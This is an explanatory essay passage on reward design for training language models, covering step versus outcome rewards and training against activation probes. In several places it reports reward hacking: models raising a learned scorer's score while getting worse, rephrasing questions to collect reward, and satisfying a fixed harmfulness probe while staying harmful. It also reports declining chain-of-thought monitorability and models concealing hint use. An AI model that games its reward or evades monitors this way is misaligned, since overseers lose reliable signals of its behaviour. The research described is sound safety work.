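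DeepSeek publishes no measurements of its attempts with process reward models, and it cautions that its failures don't rule out the approach. It does show reward hacking with a different learned scorer, which rated helpfulness. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. That scorer judged only the final part of the response, so reward hacking isn't specific to step scores. DeepSeek also excluded learned outcome reward models from reasoning tasks and relied on exact checks instead.

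It also acknowledges that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how OpenAI tested its own. The model writing the solutions stays fixed in that setting, but reinforcement learning keeps changing it to raise its score, so scoring errors that were rare at first can become common.

### What the model had learned already

Training a model on whether its final answers are correct works only if some attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 93%. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that probability falls to 1.6%, and nearly every group of 16 attempts is wasted.

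DeepSeek-V3-Base had reached its starting level through training on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's earlier experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Similar training did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, so size wasn't the only obstacle. That model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had trained in the conventional way.

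R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the model it released as DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore alternated between imitation of worked solutions and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Training | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, then reinforcement learning on answers | 77.9% |
| R1, first stage | Base model, then imitation of a few thousand edited solutions | 59.0% |
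| R1, second stage | First stage, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| R1, third stage | Base model, then imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Third stage, then more reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

R1-Zero generated the few thousand solutions used in the first stage, and people and another model edited them. The 800,000 examples include about 600,000 reasoning solutions generated by the second-stage model. DeepSeek kept these solutions only if the answer was right and the text was readable. Imitating them was enough to match R1-Zero.

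Training a model to imitate written steps is also a form of process supervision. DeepSeek avoided judging individual steps, but it used hundreds of thousands of complete solutions as training examples. Producing them took only 5,000 processor hours, a twentieth of what training R1-Zero took, because a model had already learned to write such solutions through training on final answers.

### Rewarding progress

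Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that earlier attempts to add automatically produced step scores to reinforcement learning had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. They think those scores measured the wrong thing, and that a step should be rewarded for progress, the change it makes in the probability of reaching the right answer.

This is the advantage function from the theorems on step rewards, but Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second model, the prover, which continues the solution in the learner's place. If they used the learner's own chance of success, the step rewards would add nothing, because reinforcement learning on outcomes already follows the same gradient.

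The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the learner's chance of success from 2% to 4%. A prover that gets four attempts and needs only one to be right goes from 7.8% to 15.1%, so it shows the step's value more clearly. Now suppose a step raises the learner's chance from 30% to 50%. A prover with 32 attempts succeeds almost every time with or without the step, so the step appears worthless.

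The way each step is rewarded also matters. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success from that point, instead of by how much the step changed that chance, the learner ended up only rephrasing the question. A strong prover can still solve a problem after any number of rephrasings, so each one earned a high reward.

Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward made language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters more than 7% more accurate on MATH than training with outcome rewards alone. The models also reached the same accuracy in a fifth to a sixth as many training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both learners, even though they overtook it early in training.

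The saving doesn't account for the computation needed to produce the step scores. The network that predicts progress learns from Monte Carlo labels, which take many extra rollouts. A developer who trains many models can spread that computation over all of them, but for a single run it could cancel much of the saving.

PRIME, a 2025 method, avoids these extra rollouts by using implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning, but its reward model has to process every attempt and keep training on the latest correctness labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that sampling more solutions per problem helped the reward model more than adding problems. This suits reinforcement learning, where the model being trained constantly produces new attempts.

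### Four attempts instead of sixteen

A developer can also use an existing process reward model and limit the damage it can do. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents one such method, PROGRS, which takes the average process score of all wrong attempts at a problem and subtracts it from each wrong attempt's score.

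In one example, a model tried to maximise an expression by assuming that all four variables were equal. The assumption was wrong, but the reasoning read well and scored 0.736. The wrong attempts at that problem averaged 0.643, so this one received a bonus of only 0.093. The bonuses for wrong attempts average out to zero, so the scores affect only which of those attempts the model moves away from fastest.

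Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the hardest problems in MATH. The outcome-only baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over ten evaluation runs:

| Test | Outcome only, 16 attempts | With step scores, 4 attempts | With step scores, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 59.0 |
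| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| MinervaMath | 18.8 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.0 | 35.7 | 35.1 |

Using step scores with four attempts gave better results than using sixteen attempts without step scores on five of the six tests. Without the subtraction, the step-score version with eight attempts solved 67.8% of MATH-500, less than the 68.4% solved by the outcome-only baseline with the same number of attempts. Rewarding each step directly, with four attempts, gave 65.7%.

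Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that they count attempts and tokens but not all the computation used for scoring, which can add substantially to the computation needed for training. Their scorer has 7 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the learner. Training on a text takes roughly three times the computation of reading it. If generating an attempt takes 1 unit of computation, generating and training on it takes 4, and scoring it adds about 4.7. Four scored attempts then take about 35 units, and sixteen unscored ones take 64. The reduction is about 46%, compared with 75% if scoring is left out, and neither figure includes the labels and computation used to produce the scorer.

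The large scorer may also have taught the small learner. When the learner had 7 billion parameters too, the step-score method with four attempts did worse than an outcome-only baseline on all six tests. With eight attempts, it did better than the baseline on three tests and worse on the other three.

The saving can look even larger when counted in questions instead of attempts. In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ReasonRAG to search for documents, extract evidence and answer questions, with rewards for each step. With 5,000 training examples, it outperformed Search-R1 on five sets of questions. Search-R1 learns from outcomes and used 90,000 examples.

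That is an 18-fold reduction in the number of examples, but each one required more work. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that ReasonRAG's step scores come from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a partial solution. The 18-fold figure doesn't count those continuations. The two systems also differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of step scores.

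### Checking steps against correct solutions

Scoring steps takes much less work if a program can compare each one with a worked solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) scored steps this way, using the human-written solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. A step earned credit if its result matched a calculation in the solution, and overlong answers incurred a penalty. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made five attempts at each problem.

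| Reward | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% |
| Answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% |

All five used the same number of attempts, and the comparison takes almost no computation. Palandye and colleagues don't count the work of writing the solutions, which a developer with a new set of problems would have to pay for. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the reward for steps partly depends on whether the answer is correct.

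Each result comes from a single training run, so the ten-point advantage is only tentative evidence. The low score in the last row could be due to chance or to a conflict between the two rewards.

Models that got more answers right didn't necessarily reason better. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 solutions from each model. They judged the reasoning valid in 22% of solutions from the model trained on steps alone, compared with 40% from the model trained on answers alone. The model trained on steps alone wrote long solutions that contained the right calculations but often contradicted themselves. The reasoning was valid in 60% of solutions from the model trained with 90% of the reward for steps and 10% for the answer.

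*ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human-written solutions with checkpoints that correct solutions have in common. Five strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solve each problem. GPT-5.2 then extracts the formulas and claims that recur in their correct solutions and lists different ways of writing them. During training, a program searches each attempt for these checkpoints and rewards the attempt based on the fraction it finds. Because the checkpoints come from several solutions, an attempt doesn't have to follow one route.

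The training set has 3,870 problems with an average of 7.6 checkpoints each. Building it required up to five correct solutions per problem from strong models, or 19,350 in total. After that, checking an attempt requires almost no resources. Yan and colleagues report better results than with GRPO-style training on outcomes alone, both on their own test set and on four established ones.

Reaching the checkpoints is only a moderately good sign of a correct answer. For DeepSeek-V4-pro, which was not used to create them, a randomly chosen correct attempt covered more checkpoints than an incorrect one 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method also excludes problems with fewer than three correct solutions, which are the hard problems where outcome rewards are least informative.

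### A teacher that grades every token

If a stronger model is available, a learner can skip reinforcement learning and imitate it. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters:

| Training | 2024 AIME | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

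The reinforcement learning took more than 10,000 updates and over 5 million attempts. The imitation training made two or three passes over the 800,000 examples from R1's own training, about 4.3 billion tokens. Imitation gave better results on every test with fewer examples, but those examples exist only because R1 had already made millions of attempts of its own.

Imitation has the same weakness as teacher forcing, since the learner never practises continuing its own text. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the learner write the attempt and the teacher grade every token. For a token y_t, the grade is

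log [π_teacher(y_t) / π_learner(y_t)],

where each π is the probability that the model gives to that token after the text so far. If the learner gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the grade is −2.3. Where the two models agree, the grade is close to zero. Training raises the average grade, so it changes the learner most at the points where the teacher would have written something else.

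An attempt of 5,000 tokens then receives 5,000 grades instead of one. The teacher only has to process the attempt, which is much faster than generating one, and the method needs no answer key. The learner can learn even from problems it never solves, as long as the teacher's grades are useful on the learner's text.

Like distilled step labels, the method requires a teacher better than the learner. The developer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide. DeepSeek calls ordinary distillation economical and effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

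### Why outcome rewards won in mathematics and code

Yan and colleagues at Alibaba describe outcome rewards as dominant in recent research, which they attribute to low noise, easy scaling and resistance to reward hacking. *VeriGate* adds the condition that the program checking the answers must be trustworthy. These claims cover published methods. Companies don't have to disclose how they reward the models they sell, so the leading laboratories may train theirs differently.

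A simple calculation shows when step scores pay. Let g be the cost of generating an attempt and training on it, c the cost of checking its outcome and s the cost of scoring its steps. If step scores reduce the number of attempts by a factor of k, they save money when

s < (k − 1)(g + c),

ignoring the one-off cost of creating the scorer. DeepSeek's run cost about four cents per attempt, and checking an answer adds almost nothing. Even with the sixfold saving that Setlur and colleagues measured, scoring the steps of an attempt could cost at most 20 cents. A person who needs 4.6 minutes and earns $20 an hour costs $1.53.

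A learned scorer can easily stay below 20 cents, but it has a one-off cost and makes mistakes that a learner can exploit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes precise step labels as difficult to obtain, and argues that developers should evaluate a scorer by the model it helps to train, since that is its main use. Evidence of that kind is limited. The clearest savings come from learners with at most 9 billion parameters, and PROGRS lost much of its advantage when the learner was as large as the scorer.

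In mathematics and code, a developer can generate more attempts instead of supervising steps. This uses each attempt less efficiently, but it requires no new labels and no second model to maintain. It works as long as the model being trained sometimes succeeds.

### When an attempt is expensive to check

If checking an outcome costs $10, perhaps because it takes a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time, the same sixfold saving would justify spending up to $50 per attempt on scoring the steps, which makes it reasonable to pay people to do it. The sixfold figure comes from work on mathematics problems and may not hold for such tasks, but even a twofold saving would justify spending $10 per attempt on scoring steps.

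Even when answers can be checked, slow checks can limit training. DeepSeek writes that long evaluation times kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering tasks. R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench's short programming problems, compared with 36.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally trained model with the same base. R1's lead was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from software projects. It scored 49.2% there, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

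When outcomes are slow to check, step scores are also harder to produce. Monte Carlo labels need many outcome checks per solution, so they multiply the checking that the developer wants to avoid. Alternatives that need fewer checks get more information from the outcomes already collected.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward individual steps in robot tasks, where each attempt takes real time. They train a classifier to tell whether a situation and action come from a successful or a failed attempt. If the classifier gives a probability f that a step came from a successful attempt, the step earns a bonus proportional to log[f/(1 − f)], up to a limit. The logarithm is 1.1 at f = 75% and zero at 50%. The robot still receives the reward for completing the task.

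Tsao and colleagues proved that the bonus doesn't change which policies are best if actions have deterministic results and the classifier's estimates come from simple counts. This is because an action that has led to success once can do so again. In their experiments, a pretrained robot-control model improved roughly twice as fast with the method. That comparison covers only training on the task and excludes the classifier's computation, which probably takes little time compared with running the robot. The classifier needs successful attempts to learn from, so the method helps little before the first success.

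Some tasks have no reliable outcome check, however much a developer spends. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates, because longer training against a learned reward led to reward hacking. A step scorer for essays would also be a learned reward, and without a reliable way to judge the finished essay, a developer couldn't use the method in PROGRS to limit the scorer's mistakes.

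## Supervising the hidden activations of language models

Process reward models score only the text a language model writes. But the model can compute an answer in its hidden activations before it writes any steps, so researchers have tried applying the training signal directly to those activations.

### What written steps can leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps are the ones that led to the answer. Labeling each step right or wrong doesn't test this. A model trained to write out the carries for 128 + 367 could get 495 another way and still write the correct carries, so every step would be labeled right. The standard CLRS network seems to have done something similar when it treated the hints for insertion sort as a separate task.

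The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without any written working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was at most about 6 minutes. These estimates appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

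The test measures what a model can do without writing out its steps. When the model is free to write them, it may still rely on them, but a developer can no longer assume that it needs to.

OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought, and better pretraining is one cause. In its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without written steps, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could also make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

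Written steps are most informative when a model can't do without them. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise? A case study*, Dhoot reports this pattern in eleven models. They readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the computation when a hint required real computation. If the longest task models can do without writing out steps has risen from 6 minutes to 40, many problems that once required written steps no longer do.

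*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading a model's chain of thought catches more misbehaviour than watching its actions alone, and that longer chains are usually more informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

### Training with a probe's score

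A linear probe gives the activations h at one layer the score w·h + b. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. If the direction separates toxic responses from harmless ones, training can push the model's activations toward the harmless side.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on a version of the billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B that had no safety training. The model had to respond to toxic comments from online discussions. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's responses, which a text classifier had labelled.

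In one method, Wehner and Fritz used the probe to select the training data. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and they paired the responses with the lowest and highest probe scores. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. For comparison, they also selected pairs with the text classifier, so that training depended only on outputs.

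They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The held-out probes were trained before DPO but were not used in it.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
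| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced the share of toxic responses, which was 23% before training. The text classifier did slightly best, but it was also used to measure toxicity, which favours it, and on 100 test prompts the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses. The methods differed more in their effect on the probes, which stayed more accurate when probes had chosen the pairs. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell such pairs apart preserves the features that a probe reads.

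Their other method adds the probe's estimate of toxicity, p(h), to the usual loss for imitating text:

L = L_text + λ p(h).

This could suit a developer who wants the information in an unfiltered data set but not its tone. Ordinary training on 10,000 toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and the penalty lowered that only to 35%. All of these results come from single runs, and ordinary training gave 40% in another of their experiments, so a difference of three points could easily be chance.

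A classifier can also find toxicity in the text itself. Probes should be more useful for properties such as dishonesty, which a reader often can't detect.

### Refitting the probe as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests both harmfulness and dishonesty. In the simplest version, each token of a response adds

max(0, 1 + z(h))

to the loss, where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. A second term limits how much the model changes on ordinary instructions.

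When the probe stayed fixed, the model learned to satisfy it but remained harmful. Updating the probe after every change to the model reduced harmfulness substantially. The updates reused the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, so they required additional computation but no further labels.

On Mistral 7B, this method gave less harmful answers than DPO at similar levels of general ability, even with fewer examples. In the test of resistance to attacks, DPO had 750 pairs, which amounts to the same number of labelled texts as this method used. This count excludes the separate prompts the model responds to during training. The method also made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure. New probes could still detect both properties after training.

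The trained models rarely refused harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish. The probe was used only to identify which activations to avoid, and many responses besides a refusal avoid them.

### Probes as cheap judges

Probes can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained the probes to predict how Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled claims and corrections. During reinforcement learning, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected each doubtful claim, and the probes scored its retractions and corrections.

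Computing these rewards for 300 updates cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for querying Gemini each time. The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 30%.

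The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the trained model's text. That makes the reward more reliable, because training can't change the activations that a given text produces in the frozen copy. But the reward then depends only on the text, so it doesn't constrain how the trained model arrives at that text.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise puts a probe on a frozen model, and its 3,766 labels cost about $2.43. More labels would have helped little, since in a related test the probe's F1 rose from 0.805 with 100 training questions to only 0.834 with 1,000.

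### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

A developer can also stop a model from using a concept while it learns. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the training program replaces h with

h − (h·v) v,

which leaves nothing along v. Training can't reduce the error by using the concept, so the model has to learn the task some other way. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits this method, concept ablation fine-tuning, to Casademunt and colleagues.

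*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes a model that learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it, and showed that behaviour in 88% of tests. After training, switching off four features found by a sparse autoencoder made no difference, but switching off features during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of programming ability. The autoencoder needed no concept labels. The four features were those unusually active in the contexts where the behaviour appeared.

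Someone still has to decide which features to remove. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares two choices in ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text. Blocking features that reflected artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The variant in *Unsupervised Identification* avoids labelled directions by finding the direction in the weight changes that fine-tuning produces.

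### Steering towards a trait to avoid learning it

Preventative steering does the opposite of removal. The developer adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning,

h + εv,

and stops adding it afterwards. Since v already supplies the trait, the model doesn't need to learn it from the data.

A trait's direction in activation space is the average activation on responses that show the trait, minus the average on responses that don't. Computing it takes few examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) pairs each of 20 questions with five phrasings of an instruction to show the trait, which gives 100 responses per trait.

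Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. The gradient pushed the activations further along the "evil" direction without steering, and pushed them back with steering. When they cancelled this push back, steering protected the model less well but still helped, so the push explains only part of the protection. Steering along a random direction of the same length barely helped.

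They also compared steering with a method that needs no access to activations, which adds a prompt asking for the trait during training and removes the prompt afterwards. To measure the side effects, they wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn.

| Method during fine-tuning | "Evil" score, 0–100 | Capital letters in answers |
|---|---|---|
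| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Prompt that asks for the trait | 31.5 | 54.8% |

The prompt worked about as well as steering here, and both methods blocked nearly half of the harmless habit. Steering worked clearly better when the model already had the trait. In one such test, steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while the prompts lowered it by less than 1 point.

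Steering can also change behaviour that nobody targeted. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination in models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The hallucination score stayed at 70% or higher even at the strongest setting, but harmful requests succeeded much less often, falling from 91% to 6% in the largest model, while general ability hardly changed. Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, had smaller effects on safety, but it made each model less safe on at least one test. On one test, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Each result is from a single run.

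*VSPO* (2026) uses steering during reinforcement learning to vary a model's attempts along a chosen direction, so that training can reinforce the better ones.

### How many examples a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. A few hundred examples were enough for most of the probes, but the number depends on the concept the probe detects. The main results are for Gemma-3-27B, whose weights stayed fixed.

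| What the probe detects | Examples for half of the improvement (median) | Examples until improvement levels off | AUC on kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes situation | 22 | 110–170 | 0.98 |
| A reply that could injure someone | 22 | mostly 110–350 | 0.86 |
| A reply that follows the instruction | 164 | 350 to over 590 | 0.80 |

Within a single kind of conversation, a probe achieved half of its improvement with 7 to 11 examples, whatever the concept, so following an instruction isn't harder to detect there than other concepts. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document that the user supplied. Training on examples of one failure does little to help the probe detect the others, so it needs examples of each.

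Collecting more examples of the wrong kinds doesn't help much. When the prompt for writing the conversations didn't list the kinds the probe would face, the instruction probe reached an AUC of only 0.71 with 590 examples. Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached 0.98. Checkervarty therefore recommends listing the kinds, generating examples of each, and testing how well a probe trained on one kind works on the rest.

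The order of the three concepts was the same on three smaller models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and on real conversations instead of generated ones.

### Keeping chosen information readable

All of these methods need the property to be readable from the activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, makes that a goal of training. Small linear classifiers, called heads, learn together with the model to predict chosen facts y from its activations:

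L = L_text + w L_heads(h, y).

In the larger experiment, the facts were whether certain words occurred in the text, which a program can label without human annotators. Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and then tested it with new probes that had not been used in training.

| Words made readable | Increase in text loss, in nats | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
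| None | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase of 0.010 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, though the measurement is also consistent with no reduction. For 512 words, the reduction is 13% to 18%. The drawback here is lower model quality rather than a need for more labels.

The new probes were essential. In one version with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, but the new probes showed that the words were no more readable than before. Giving rare words more weight fixed this.

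Readable information can also help check a model's description of itself. Dingeto trained a second model to describe the activations in words and used a probe to check that model's statements. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. None of this shows that the model uses the information to produce its answer. Testing that requires an intervention, as in interchange intervention training.

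### The cost of checking again

A probe can get worse even when nobody trains the model against it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) built probes from up to 1,000 examples each for models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models for other purposes. Depending on the type of fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC. Storing the models' parameters with less precision caused a loss that large in fewer than 4% of the probes.

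The information usually survived but moved to a different direction. Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by matching the new activations to the old ones, which takes no labels. Dingeto found the same on small models, where the probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 training steps and recovered after a similar adjustment.

Training against a probe can lead to reward hacking, as it did with the fixed harmfulness probe. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique", because it may leave developers unable to notice when something is wrong. The experiments with preference training and updated probes are evidence against an absolute ban, but the largest model trained against a probe in those experiments had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

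A developer who trains this way needs fresh labelled examples to confirm that the probe still measures the right thing. If the probe classifies 90% of responses correctly, estimating that accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 new labels. That is about three quarters of the 500 that Wehner and Fritz used to train each probe. If the developer then uses the result to choose between training runs, the model has been selected using those labels, and the next check needs new ones.

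The checks require examples of the unwanted behaviour, so developers have to label more responses as training makes that behaviour rarer. To find 100 toxic responses, a developer has to label about 700 when 14% of responses are toxic, and 10,000 once training has reduced the rate to 1%.
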